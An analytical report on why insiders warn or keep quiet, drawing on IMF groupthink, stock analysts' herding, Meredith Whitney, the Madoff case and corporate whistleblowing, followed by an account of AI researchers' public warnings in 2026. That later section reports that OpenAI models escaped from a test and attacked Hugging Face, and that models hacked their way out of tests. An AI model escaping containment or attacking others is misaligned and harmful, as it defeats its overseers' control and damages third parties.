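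The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which examines the Fund's work and reports to its board, later investigated why the Fund had given no clear warning. It found that the Fund, in its main message from 2004 to 2007, had been overconfident about large financial institutions and had downplayed the risks of housing booms (IMF Independent Evaluation Office 2011, foreword). The office blamed a "high degree of groupthink", a general belief that a major crisis in a large advanced economy was unlikely, and "intellectual capture", meaning that staff deferred too readily to the experts and authorities they were supposed to be checking (IMF Independent Evaluation Office 2011). It also found that staff had too little incentive to express contrarian views. Some senior staff told the evaluators that strongly disagreeing with the prevailing opinion could ruin a career.

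These causes would have affected different people. Some economists would have seen nothing to warn about because they believed that rich countries don't have banking crises, while others would have suspected trouble but kept quiet because they feared for their promotions. The evaluators found evidence of both, but they couldn't say how many economists belonged to each group. They relied partly on interviews and a staff survey carried out after the crisis, when it was more comfortable for economists to remember being afraid to speak than to remember missing the danger.

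In their formal response, published as IMF (2011), the Fund's staff said they had written about many of the weaknesses behind the crisis but had misjudged how much these mattered for the whole system. If so, they had published the individual facts without drawing the alarming conclusion. That could be an honest mistake, but one would also expect it from cautious authors who mention every danger somewhere and leave readers to judge the combined risk.

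### What happens to analysts who stand out

The IMF's evaluators had to rely on what staff said about their careers. Stock analysts offer harder evidence because they publish forecasts of companies' profits under their own names, and those forecasts can be checked within months. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon used such forecasts in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000), which followed more than 8,000 American analysts between 1983 and 1996.

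One study found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. Among analysts whose forecasts had been equally accurate, inexperienced ones were also more likely to lose their jobs if their forecasts had been far from the average of other analysts' forecasts. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the average, as one would expect if they knew this.

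Analysts' forecasting records are some of the best evidence for reputational herding because they come from real careers. Their main weakness is that they show when an analyst stopped publishing forecasts but not why, and some analysts may have left for better jobs.

The study treats forecasts that are too high the same as those that are too low, but a warning is a pessimistic forecast. Hong and Kubik's *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003) examined optimism as well as accuracy, using data on about 12,000 analysts up to 2000. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but among equally accurate ones, those who were more optimistic than their peers did better. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, when analysts covered companies whose shares their own employer had helped to sell. An analyst who was gloomy about such a company annoyed her employer's client, in addition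 to risking an error.

Michael Clement and Senyo Tse reported in 2005 that experienced analysts and those with good records made bolder forecasts. They also found that bold forecasts were more accurate on average than forecasts that followed other analysts, so analysts who conformed were probably leaving out useful information.

In *Who Herds?* (2006), Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati found that analysts exaggerated their differences from the crowd. If analysts report their honest best guess, a forecast above the average should turn out too high about half the time. Such forecasts were too high more often than that, and forecasts below the average were too low more often. This is compatible with the result from Hong and his colleagues, who compared beginners with veterans. Beginners may exaggerate less than veterans even if the typical analyst exaggerates.

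Owen Lamont found a similar pattern in the economic forecasts that *Business Week* collected each year. As forecasters became older and better established, their predictions became more extreme and less accurate. So experience may free people to say what they think or to say something striking, and a listener who hears a famous expert depart from the consensus can't tell which from the departure alone.

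### Meredith Whitney's first forecast

On 31 October 2007, Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst at CIBC World Markets, told clients that Citigroup, then one of the world's largest banks, was short of capital. She thought it would have to raise more than $30 billion by selling assets, cutting its dividend or finding new investors. She had worked on Wall Street since the early 1990s, so she had more experience than the beginners whom Hong and his colleagues had found most at risk.

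Citigroup's shares fell almost 7% the next day. Whitney told *The Times* of London she had received several death threats, and said people were afraid to be negative about such an important bank. On 4 November Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, resigned. In January the bank cut its dividend by 41%, and by then it had arranged to raise more than $20 billion from outside investors.

Whitney's report probably did not bring down Citigroup's chief executive on its own. On the day Prince resigned, Citigroup announced that it expected to write off another $8 billion to $11 billion on investments linked to risky mortgages. Her report had not caused those losses. The head of Merrill Lynch, another large financial firm, had left a few days earlier after similar losses, and Whitney had not written the report that preceded his exit.

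The same problem makes it hard to say how far Whitney's example influenced other analysts. On 19 November William Tanona of Goldman Sachs told clients to sell Citigroup's shares and predicted $15 billion of further write-offs. He may have found this easier because Whitney had gone first, but he also had two weeks of new information from the bank, which would have been reason enough. Her influence can be separated reasonably well from that of the bank's news only in the four days between her report and Citigroup's announcement, which included a weekend.

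Whitney's warning had some advantages over most of the others in this report. She based it on published accounts, so any reader could check her arithmetic. Investors who found it convincing could act on it at once, without asking permission or announcing that they agreed with her. The share price then fell, which showed everyone else that many people had taken her seriously. Colleagues in a laboratory or a space agency have no comparable way to see within a day how many of them privately agree with a warning.

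### Her second forecast

By 2010 Whitney was famous and had her own research firm. On 19 December she told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the United States could see 50 to 100 or more "sizable" defaults by local governments, totalling hundreds of billions of dollars. Asked when, she said people should start to worry within the next 12 months. She reasoned that states were short of money and would cut support for cities and counties, some of which would then stop paying their debts.

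This did not happen. The largest failure of 2011 was the bankruptcy of Jefferson County, Alabama, which owed about $4 billion. Even Detroit's bankruptcy in 2013, the largest by an American city, involved about $18 billion. Investors who kept an ordinary selection of municipal bonds earned more than 10% in 2011.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later counted 2,521 municipal defaults between 1970 and 2011, or about 60 a year, most of them on bonds that no agency had rated. Someone who ignored the word "sizable" could therefore claim that Whitney's prediction of 50 to 100 defaults had been about right. The same argument can't defend her claim of hundreds of billions of dollars in defaults, which was the part that frightened people.

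Municipal bond specialists disputed the forecast almost at once, while ordinary investors pulled billions of dollars out of municipal bond funds. Those withdrawals had begun before she spoke, so she can't have caused all of them, but the pattern resembles the response to Iben Browning's earthquake forecast.

Whitney, unlike Browning, really had been right before, and it is worth working out how much that should have counted. Suppose that 5% of analysts who make dramatic forecasts are exceptionally good and are right 60% of the time, while the other 95% are right 10% of the time. Before anyone has a record, a dramatic forecast has a 12.5% chance of coming true. After one success, the chance that the analyst is exceptional rises from 5% to 24%, and the chance that her next dramatic forecast comes true rises to

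0.24 × 0.6 + 0.76 × 0.1 = 22%

Her record makes the second forecast nearly twice as credible as a stranger's, but the forecast is still much more likely to be wrong than right. Even that increase holds only if she understands city finances as well as she understands banks. A bank that runs short of capital can collapse in days, but a city can usually raise taxes or cut services before it stops paying bondholders.

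Past success with a dramatic forecast may even be a sign of poor judgment. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang examined economists' predictions in a *Wall Street Journal* survey and found that those who had been best at predicting extreme events had worse records overall. People who often predict extreme events will occasionally be right, and others remember those forecasts.

The personal risk of speaking didn't offer much guidance either. The threats in 2007 are a reason to believe that Whitney meant what she said, but by 2010 she ran a business that needed clients, so a frightening forecast on national television could bring in money. She may have been just as sincere the second time, but she lacked comparable evidence.

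### The man who told only the regulator

In 1999 a Boston investment firm asked one of its employees, Harry Markopolos, to copy the strategy of Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager who reported remarkably steady profits. Markopolos soon decided that the profits were impossible. He took his doubts to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, instead of publishing them as Whitney had.

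Madoff claimed to buy shares in large companies and to protect against losses with options. Markopolos calculated that there weren't enough of these options on the exchanges to protect the billions of dollars Madoff was thought to manage. He also noticed that Madoff reported a profit in about 96% of months over more than 14 years. If each month had a 70% chance of a profit, the chance of a record that good would have been far below one in a trillion.

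Harry Markopolos sent the SEC five warnings about Bernard Madoff between May 2000 and April 2008. In the longest, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud* (2005), he listed about 30 reasons for suspicion and said it was highly likely that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Madoff confessed in December 2008, when his customers' statements showed about $65 billion that didn't exist.

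The SEC's inspector general reviewed the failure in 2009 and found that SEC lawyers in New York opened an investigation after the 2005 warning but never took the basic step of checking with an independent party whether Madoff's trades had happened. The lawyers were sceptical of Markopolos partly because he was neither an employee of Madoff's nor an investor with him. They closed the case in January 2008.

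Markopolos was far from the only person who suspected Madoff. In 2003, staff at Renaissance Technologies, a highly successful hedge fund company with some money in Madoff's scheme, exchanged emails questioning how his returns were possible. They cut their investment but did not raise the alarm, and the SEC learned of their doubts only when its examiners came across the emails in 2004. Some large Wall Street firms also avoided dealing with Madoff. All these firms could protect their own money by staying away, and they had little to gain by explaining why.

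A private report to an authority can't start a tipping process in such a group. Markopolos's first warning didn't bring anyone at Renaissance closer to speaking, because nobody there knew he had given it. The SEC's inaction was just as hard to see. If he had published his analysis and the SEC had ignored it, other sceptics could at least have asked why. A warning can even increase public confidence if it leads to a superficial investigation. Madoff could reassure hesitant investors by telling them that the SEC had examined his firm.

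Publicity might not have been enough, though. In May 2001 the trade publication *MARHedge* and the weekly *Barron's* ran articles questioning Madoff's returns, but investors kept sending him money for another seven years. Neither article accused him outright of fraud, so readers could have concluded that he had a clever secret, or even that he was cheating other people on their behalf.

Markopolos feared that Madoff or some of Madoff's customers might have him killed, and he asked the SEC to keep his name confidential. He did not lose his job, and there is no evidence that anyone planned to harm him, but his fear was enough to keep him from publishing.

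### Who exposes corporate fraud

Markopolos was unusual in going to the authorities about a firm he didn't work for. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. No single group exposed most of them, and the people officially responsible for catching fraud exposed surprisingly few.

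| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for energy or aviation | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The SEC | 7% |

Employees ranked first because they could see what was going on. But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said that the company had fired them, made them leave or significantly changed their duties for speaking up. Dyck and his colleagues thought it remarkable that any employees spoke up, and found that they did so more often in industries where they could receive money under the law for doing so.

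The widely quoted 82% figure should be read with care. Employees exposed about a sixth of 216 frauds, and some of them stayed anonymous, so the figure rests on at most 37 cases. It also covers only frauds big enough to become public. If a worker reports a problem and her manager fixes it, the case never enters the data. The employees most likely to go to the press or to court may well be those whose companies have already punished them.

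Broader surveys give much lower figures. When the Ethics Resource Center, an American nonprofit, surveyed employees in 2011, 22% of those who had reported misconduct said they had faced retaliation. Most of those who reported had done so internally, about matters much smaller than a fraud that could ruin the company. The 22% is therefore the better guide for a researcher who takes a complaint to her manager, and the 82% for one who intends to publicly accuse a large employer of serious wrongdoing.

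Both figures cover people who reported existing wrongdoing. No comparable figure seems to exist for employees who warn of a disaster that may never come.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later study by the same three economists, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The estimate relies on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after which its former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. The economists compared how much fraud came to light at those companies and at others. If they are right, for every large company where a fraud was exposed, there were about two more where anyone who knew of one kept quiet or failed to make themselves heard.

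## AI researchers' statements, 2023 to 2026

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts Jacob Coxon's warning about AI as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading laboratories since 2023. More senior insiders had made similar claims before him. His warning stood out because current employees of the companies he accused were so quick to say he was right.

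### Three years of warnings

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no major laboratory paused. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton has put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

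At the end of that month, Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The executives may have signed because Hinton had made the subject respectable, or because they risked little by signing a single mild sentence.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Less than three weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, even though the company had just dropped its exit agreements. Neel Nanda, who worked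 at DeepMind and remained there, signed under his own name.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The letter reached about 1 million views in two days. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked it for being vague about what worried him. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, describes silence from colleagues as the usual response to such resignations.

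On 28 July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading laboratories published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatories, Fortune (2026) more than 1,200 a day after publication, and Nolan more than 1,300 by September. The figures are probably all for the same list as it grew.

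The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An employee risks very little by signing a letter that her chief executive has signed. Someone can also want the means to slow AI development without expecting a disaster, so the 1,300 signatures don't show how many signatories thought extinction likely.

### The days before Coxon's thread

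In early September, OpenAI's Sam Altman told officials at a G20 meeting that some things would go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people acted quickly, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. On 6 September the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay saying he feared nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising so fast. He called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention, as RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports.

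On Tuesday 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe fluids. That morning Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, posted his doubts about the pace. Coxon's thread appeared about six and a half hours later.

### The first day

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces several of the posts with times that match UTC, seven hours ahead of San Francisco in September. The times below for Clark and Samuel Marks come from X's post IDs, which encode when each post appeared.

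| San Francisco time | Who | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 September, 10:28 am | Aidan Clark, OpenAI | Wonders whether things are moving too fast |
| 5:04 pm | Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade |
| 6:27 pm | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Coxon is correct; the chance within ten years is above 10% |
| 9:42 pm | Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | Doesn't know his probability of extinction, but finds the pace "frankly terrifying" |
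| 11:18 pm | Samuel Marks, Anthropic | AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction |
| Wednesday 9 September, 9:15 am | Anna Wang, Anthropic | The sentiment is common among her peers, and no viable scientific plan exists |
| 2:24 pm | Drake Thomas, Anthropic | Would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival |

Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". By Thursday, Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, had also written that Coxon was right.

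The researchers did not all endorse the same claim. Hubinger and Turner quoted the post in which Coxon described what researchers believe. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best, so he did not endorse the charge that the company was behaving irresponsibly. Wang quoted the opening post, which makes that charge. Wolfe quoted Hubinger rather than Coxon, perhaps because it is easier to agree publicly with someone who still works in the field than with someone who has just denounced it.

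Reports of these events disagree about the dates, mostly because of time zones. Coxon's thread appeared on Tuesday afternoon in San Francisco, which was 1:04 on Wednesday morning in London. Huamani (2026) therefore dates it to Tuesday. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, places Hubinger's reply on the following day, although Hubinger posted it 83 minutes after Coxon's thread. Nolan's date of Monday is a mistake.

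The view counts reported for Coxon's opening post also differ because they were taken at different times. Harding, in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*, reported 86 million views by Wednesday morning. Mills found more than 115 million later that day, Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million by Thursday afternoon, and Slashdot reported more than 170 million ten days after the post. Nearly nine-tenths of the views therefore came in the first two days.

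Some lower figures refer to other posts. Zeteo's figure of 24.1 million views is for the third post in Coxon's thread. The BBC's figure of more than 10 million, repeated in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, seems to be an early count for Hubinger's reply. That reply had passed 40 million views by the time Zeteo copied it. X can count the same person more than once, so the number of readers may be lower than the 170 million views.

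### From the replies to the executives

The New York Times reported that in private that week, workers pressed their executives for a pause and some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. The Irish Times also ran the report.

Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". Sam Altman said at a staff meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

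On Saturday 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the effort. The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as quoted by paddo.

Amodei and Coxon agreed much more about the danger than about what to do. Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Employees who had kept quiet could now express concern without contradicting their chief executive, as long as they did not ask for a ban.

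CNN reported on 16 September that dozens of people in the industry had publicly supported Coxon's statements. A day later OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). Anyone who spoke after that might have been reacting to Coxon, the executives, the new incidents or all three.

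On 29 September Reuters reported on filmed testimonies by current and former OpenAI and DeepMind staff, which the nonprofit Palisade Research had collected. The Jerusalem Post ran the story as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Nanda gave his estimate of at least 10%, and Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI described the laboratories as racing one another "kind of blindfolded". Participants also said that the laboratories celebrated employees who built new models more than those who urged caution. If so, staff had reason to keep quiet even if nobody threatened them.

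Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, was unimpressed by the executives' change of tone. He told Reuters, "Their version of pacing the frontier is 'don't speed up a lot.'"

### October and November

David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, announced his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October. Sky News Arabia's *باحث سابق في غوغل يحذر من خطر جائحة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that he urged AI companies to learn from how other industries manage danger. His request was narrower than Coxon's, and someone who thinks extinction is unlikely could support it.

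The warnings in November were more urgent. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, by then head of the AI Futures Project, as saying he was "scared, sad, and angry" because he now expected AI to start improving itself explosively in 2027. Paul Christiano, speaking in a personal capacity, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, warned that AI could soon be able to overpower humanity.

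AI researchers had some new evidence. On 5 November METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. But Anthropic had redacted the most important data, so few outsiders could check the conclusion. OpenAI then published richer data on a similar measure and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

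Christiano and Cotra are married to each other, and Cotra works for the organisation that produced the report. Their warnings, which Mother Jones prints side by side, are therefore unlikely to be independent evidence.

Other staff still preferred to remain anonymous. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes an Axios investigation with more than two dozen sources, some of whom feared that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. The sources discussed unreleased models and internal arguments about whether to release them. The September statements may have made it safer to voice an opinion about extinction, but they did not relax anyone's duty of confidentiality.

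### Who disagreed or said nothing

The response varied a good deal between companies.

| Company | Named staff who voiced alarm in September | Disagreement or silence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hubinger, Marks, Benton, Wang, Thomas | The company declined to comment on the posts |
| OpenAI | Clark, Pachocki, Wolfe, Steele, Ceron Uribe | The company declined to comment to several outlets; some staff told the BBC they did not share the fear |
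| Google DeepMind | Kirsch, Nanda; also Turner, who had left | Rishub Jain, who worked there for seven years, was sceptical |
| Meta | None of the people named here | Colin Fraser saw no real evidence for the forecasts |

Meta's staff discussed Coxon's posts privately, and its chief scientist had signed the July letter, so the empty cell doesn't mean nobody there was worried. According to a Slashdot headline, Mark Zuckerberg's position was that safety was up to each company. Meta staff who disagreed would have had to contradict him publicly, whereas worried staff at Anthropic could cite their own chief executive. Pressure at Anthropic may instead have kept sceptics quiet.

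Most employees at each of the four companies said nothing in public. Dozens supported Coxon, but more than 1,300 had signed the July letter. Some of those signatories must have thought his claim was exaggerated, and others presumably agreed with it but didn't want to say so alone.

Some of the more detailed disagreement came from outside these companies. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter on the subject, believes that Coxon was sincere and that many laboratory employees share his views, though perhaps not most. But in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He takes seriously other AI disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

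Lambert thinks insiders overestimate the effect of using AI to build AI, because models remain weak at some kinds of reasoning and companies still need people to make decisions. He also suspects that working among believers distorts their judgement. Many of them bet on AI early and have been right repeatedly. He admits this is impressive but doesn't think it proves they are right about what comes next. Meredith Whitney, for example, correctly predicted that Citigroup would cut its dividend, but her later forecast of widespread defaults on city bonds was wrong.

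The security experts in Peter Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* argued that the incidents already on record justified tighter oversight but not panic. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI developers use, dismissed the fears as a distraction, but also said people would have to shut the laboratories down if their models proved unsafe.

### What was new

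By 2026 people were used to researchers resigning with predictions of disaster. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found Coxon's resignation less shocking than the responses to it. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, where he led research on preventing the outcome he described, but he estimated its probability publicly and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for superintelligence.

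In September 2026 several ordinary employees confirmed, individually and within a day, an outgoing colleague's account of what people at their companies believed. Two years earlier, every serving OpenAI employee who signed the letter about the right to warn had done so anonymously. The September statements had partial precedents. In 2023 Amodei had said there was a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, but as a chief executive he had no manager to offend. The employees who signed the July letter were asking for tools, not publishing estimates.

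Only some of the researchers who made statements in September gave a number. Wolfe declined to, and neither Marks nor Wang put a probability on extinction in their posts. People who describe the September statements as a set of 10% estimates attribute Hubinger's figure to colleagues who did not give one.

### Why September?

The order of events allows a rough test of four explanations for why so many insiders spoke at once: a tipping process, a common shock, a more receptive public, and organised amplification.

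In a tipping process, people who already hold a view say so because others have. The first day's posts fit this well. Hubinger confirmed what Coxon had written, and Wolfe joined in after Hubinger. Turner wrote that his day job had been thinking about how to stop AI from killing everyone, so he had not come to the idea that week. People with secure positions might also speak early. Hubinger and Marks, who both led teams, did post before Wang, but she may have posted later only because she had been asleep.

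The tipping explanation fits less well with what happened before the thread. Pachocki and Clark had already spoken, so Coxon did not break a complete silence. Some of those who followed him had never hidden their views. Christiano had co-written an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, calls him a longstanding believer. The Algorithmic Bridge describes Coxon as unusual among his peers because he had never spoken publicly about his fears. Many of these researchers were stating their views more bluntly and to a much larger audience than before, which is a smaller change than the one Kuran described in Iran.

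If the July attack on Hugging Face and the speed of progress were a common shock, alarm should have grown across companies whether or not anyone set an example, and it did. Nine people told the New York Times that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had gathered after the attack to discuss what to do, and that many had agreed companies were building AI too fast. The July letter and Pachocki's essay both came before Coxon's statements. Coxon told TIME, in remarks reprinted in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he left because things were speeding up and were not under control. Marks also cited models that had hacked their way out of tests.

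But the shock cannot explain the timing of the posts. Coxon's thread came six weeks after the July letter, and five people at the laboratories posted within the next 22 hours. They were plainly responding to the thread or to one another. A common shock better explains the November warnings, which followed new evidence about how fast AI was improving.

Staff also told CNN that they felt urgency because they expected to lose bargaining power as AI became able to replace them, and they wanted to use that power while they still had it. This could make people speak up even if their estimate of the danger had not changed.

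Lambert's main explanation is that the Hugging Face attack and results such as Navier–Stokes had made the public more receptive by September than it had been to earlier warnings. Coxon said much the same in an interview quoted by Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, calling it "basically a question of timing". Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against data centres in February and March. By September at least 71% opposed having one built locally, partly because of the price of electricity.

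Coxon's post got about 28 times as many views as Leike's, which is consistent with the public having become more receptive to the same message. However, Pachocki, who was far more senior, reached the same public with an essay two days before Coxon's post, and it caused nothing comparable. Coxon's blunter wording probably mattered. A more receptive public also can't easily explain Hubinger's reply, because after 83 minutes he could hardly have known how famous the thread would become. It may explain later replies such as Wang's, which came when the thread already had tens of millions of views.

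Hubinger's reply must also have helped the thread spread, so insiders' statements partly caused the public reaction. Lichtenberg connects this reaction with what Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Kuran and Sunstein note that this can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, so the thread's reach is not evidence for or against the risk.

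Some of the thread's amplification was organised. Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an interview before posting it. According to paddo, sceptics found that the newspaper's story appeared 18 minutes before the thread and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Lambert suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups in advance, which he considers normal practice, and calls the result "an opportunistic media coordination". He doesn't think anyone involved expected the thread to spread so far.

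The replies from laboratory staff came over most of a day and differed about whether to defend Anthropic and whether to give a number. If campaigners had also arranged these replies, they might have arrived closer together and made more similar points. The post by Senator Bernie Sanders that Lambert links to appeared about 15 hours after the thread, when Hubinger, Wolfe and Marks had already written their posts. Far more people backed the July letter, but it made less of an impression on the public. Someone may have warned Hubinger in advance, but no evidence of that has emerged.

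A combination of explanations fits best. The attack and the pace of progress made many researchers more willing to speak during the summer, and Coxon's example prompted several of them to do so on 8 and 9 September. The newspaper story and public opinion help explain why their warnings got much more attention than Sharma's.

### Were the warnings marketing?

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June and hoped for a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, while OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messages could be "PR and marketing". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports the related charge that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation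 that would favour the largest firms.

A product that could destroy the world must be very powerful, so an investor might read the prediction in Coxon's thread of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" as a sign that the product will sell well.

Coxon replied that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left before any of his shares there vested. This answers the charge for Anthropic, but he still owned shares in OpenAI and could have profited if his warning had made investors keener on AI companies in general. However, he also accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, which makes that motive less likely.

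Thomas replied that he would burn his equity for a slightly better chance of survival. This is weaker evidence of his sincerity than it seems, because he had not burned it, and anyone can say what they would do in a trade that nobody is offering. The participants in Palisade's project also insisted that they were sincere, but this doesn't show that they were, since marketers would say the same.

A better answer is that a firm that wants to sell shares doesn't normally benefit when its head of alignment research announces that it has no plan for controlling its future product. Wendy Hall herself later pleaded with investors not to put money into such a company. Anthropic did not promote the posts, and its safety assessment in August had described the risk from its models as low.

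The theory also does not easily explain warnings from people who had left, such as Turner and Irving, although former staff may still own shares or work for organisations that depend on concern about AI. Coxon's demand for a ban on improving models would also be a strange way to seek favourable regulation, since it would hurt the leading companies most.

Anthropic's share prospectus listed existential risks to humanity among the dangers to investors. This is weak evidence either way, because companies have a legal incentive to mention anything that might go wrong.

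The marketing charge therefore seems weak against the researchers who replied to Coxon, but it is harder to dismiss for the executives. They lost little by calling for caution, their companies kept releasing models, and rules they helped design might suit them. In November, Coxon himself accused the laboratories of giving "lip service" to slowing down so that their employees would not leave in large numbers, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

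### What it cost to speak

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, which made it clearer how much Coxon had given up. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.27 trillion at the end of the day and that most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires. Coxon spent part of that day speaking to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters.

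Coxon also lost his privacy and some of his credibility. Lambert describes factions in AI that tried to discredit him with details from his X account and personal life. At Stanford on 9 November, a professor asked why he had kept his OpenAI shares if he thought the technology was so dangerous. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" but said, "I like money, bro". After a few days of mockery, he pledged to give all the proceeds to AI safety organisations.

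The pledge would mean he gave up more for his warning, but he made it under public pressure two months after the warning, so it is weak evidence of what he believed in September. At Stanford he also admitted that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, and he did not rule out returning to a laboratory. He still considered AI dangerous but doubted whether resigning had been useful.

The employees who spoke and stayed seem to have suffered much less for it. There are no reports that Anthropic or OpenAI dismissed or demoted any of them, and once Amodei had said that he mostly agreed with Coxon, it would have been awkward for Anthropic to punish people for saying the same. But Zeteo ridiculed two of them, asking why Hubinger was not busy making the plan he said was missing and why Wang took no personal responsibility.

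Coxon had lost shares, but any Anthropic employee who spoke in September and was still there in November kept theirs. Those who spoke may still miss a promotion or stop being invited to meetings, but these consequences take longer to appear and newspapers rarely report them.

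## What the AI researchers' numbers mean

Many of the figures that AI researchers gave in September 2026 were close to 10%, but they were not all estimates of the same thing. Hubinger's figure was for AI killing all humans within the next decade, and Mint reported both the outcome and the period correctly. Neel Nanda named extinction as the outcome, but The Jerusalem Post gives no period for his figure. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview, then added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

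Lists of older figures also circulate, such as those in Shendruk (2026), *Stop trusting the extinction math*, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). They give a number for each person but usually leave out the period and often the outcome.

| Who | Figure | Outcome | Period | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | September 2026, Mint |
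| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not given | September 2026, The Jerusalem Post |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | Not given | 2026, SMARTmania |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | About 10% | "Doom" | Not given | September 2026, Harford |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation | Not given | 2023, repeated in 2026 by Shendruk |
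| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | 20% | "Doom" | Not given | Listed in 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Paul Christiano, safety researcher | 46% | "Doom" | Not given | Listed in 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
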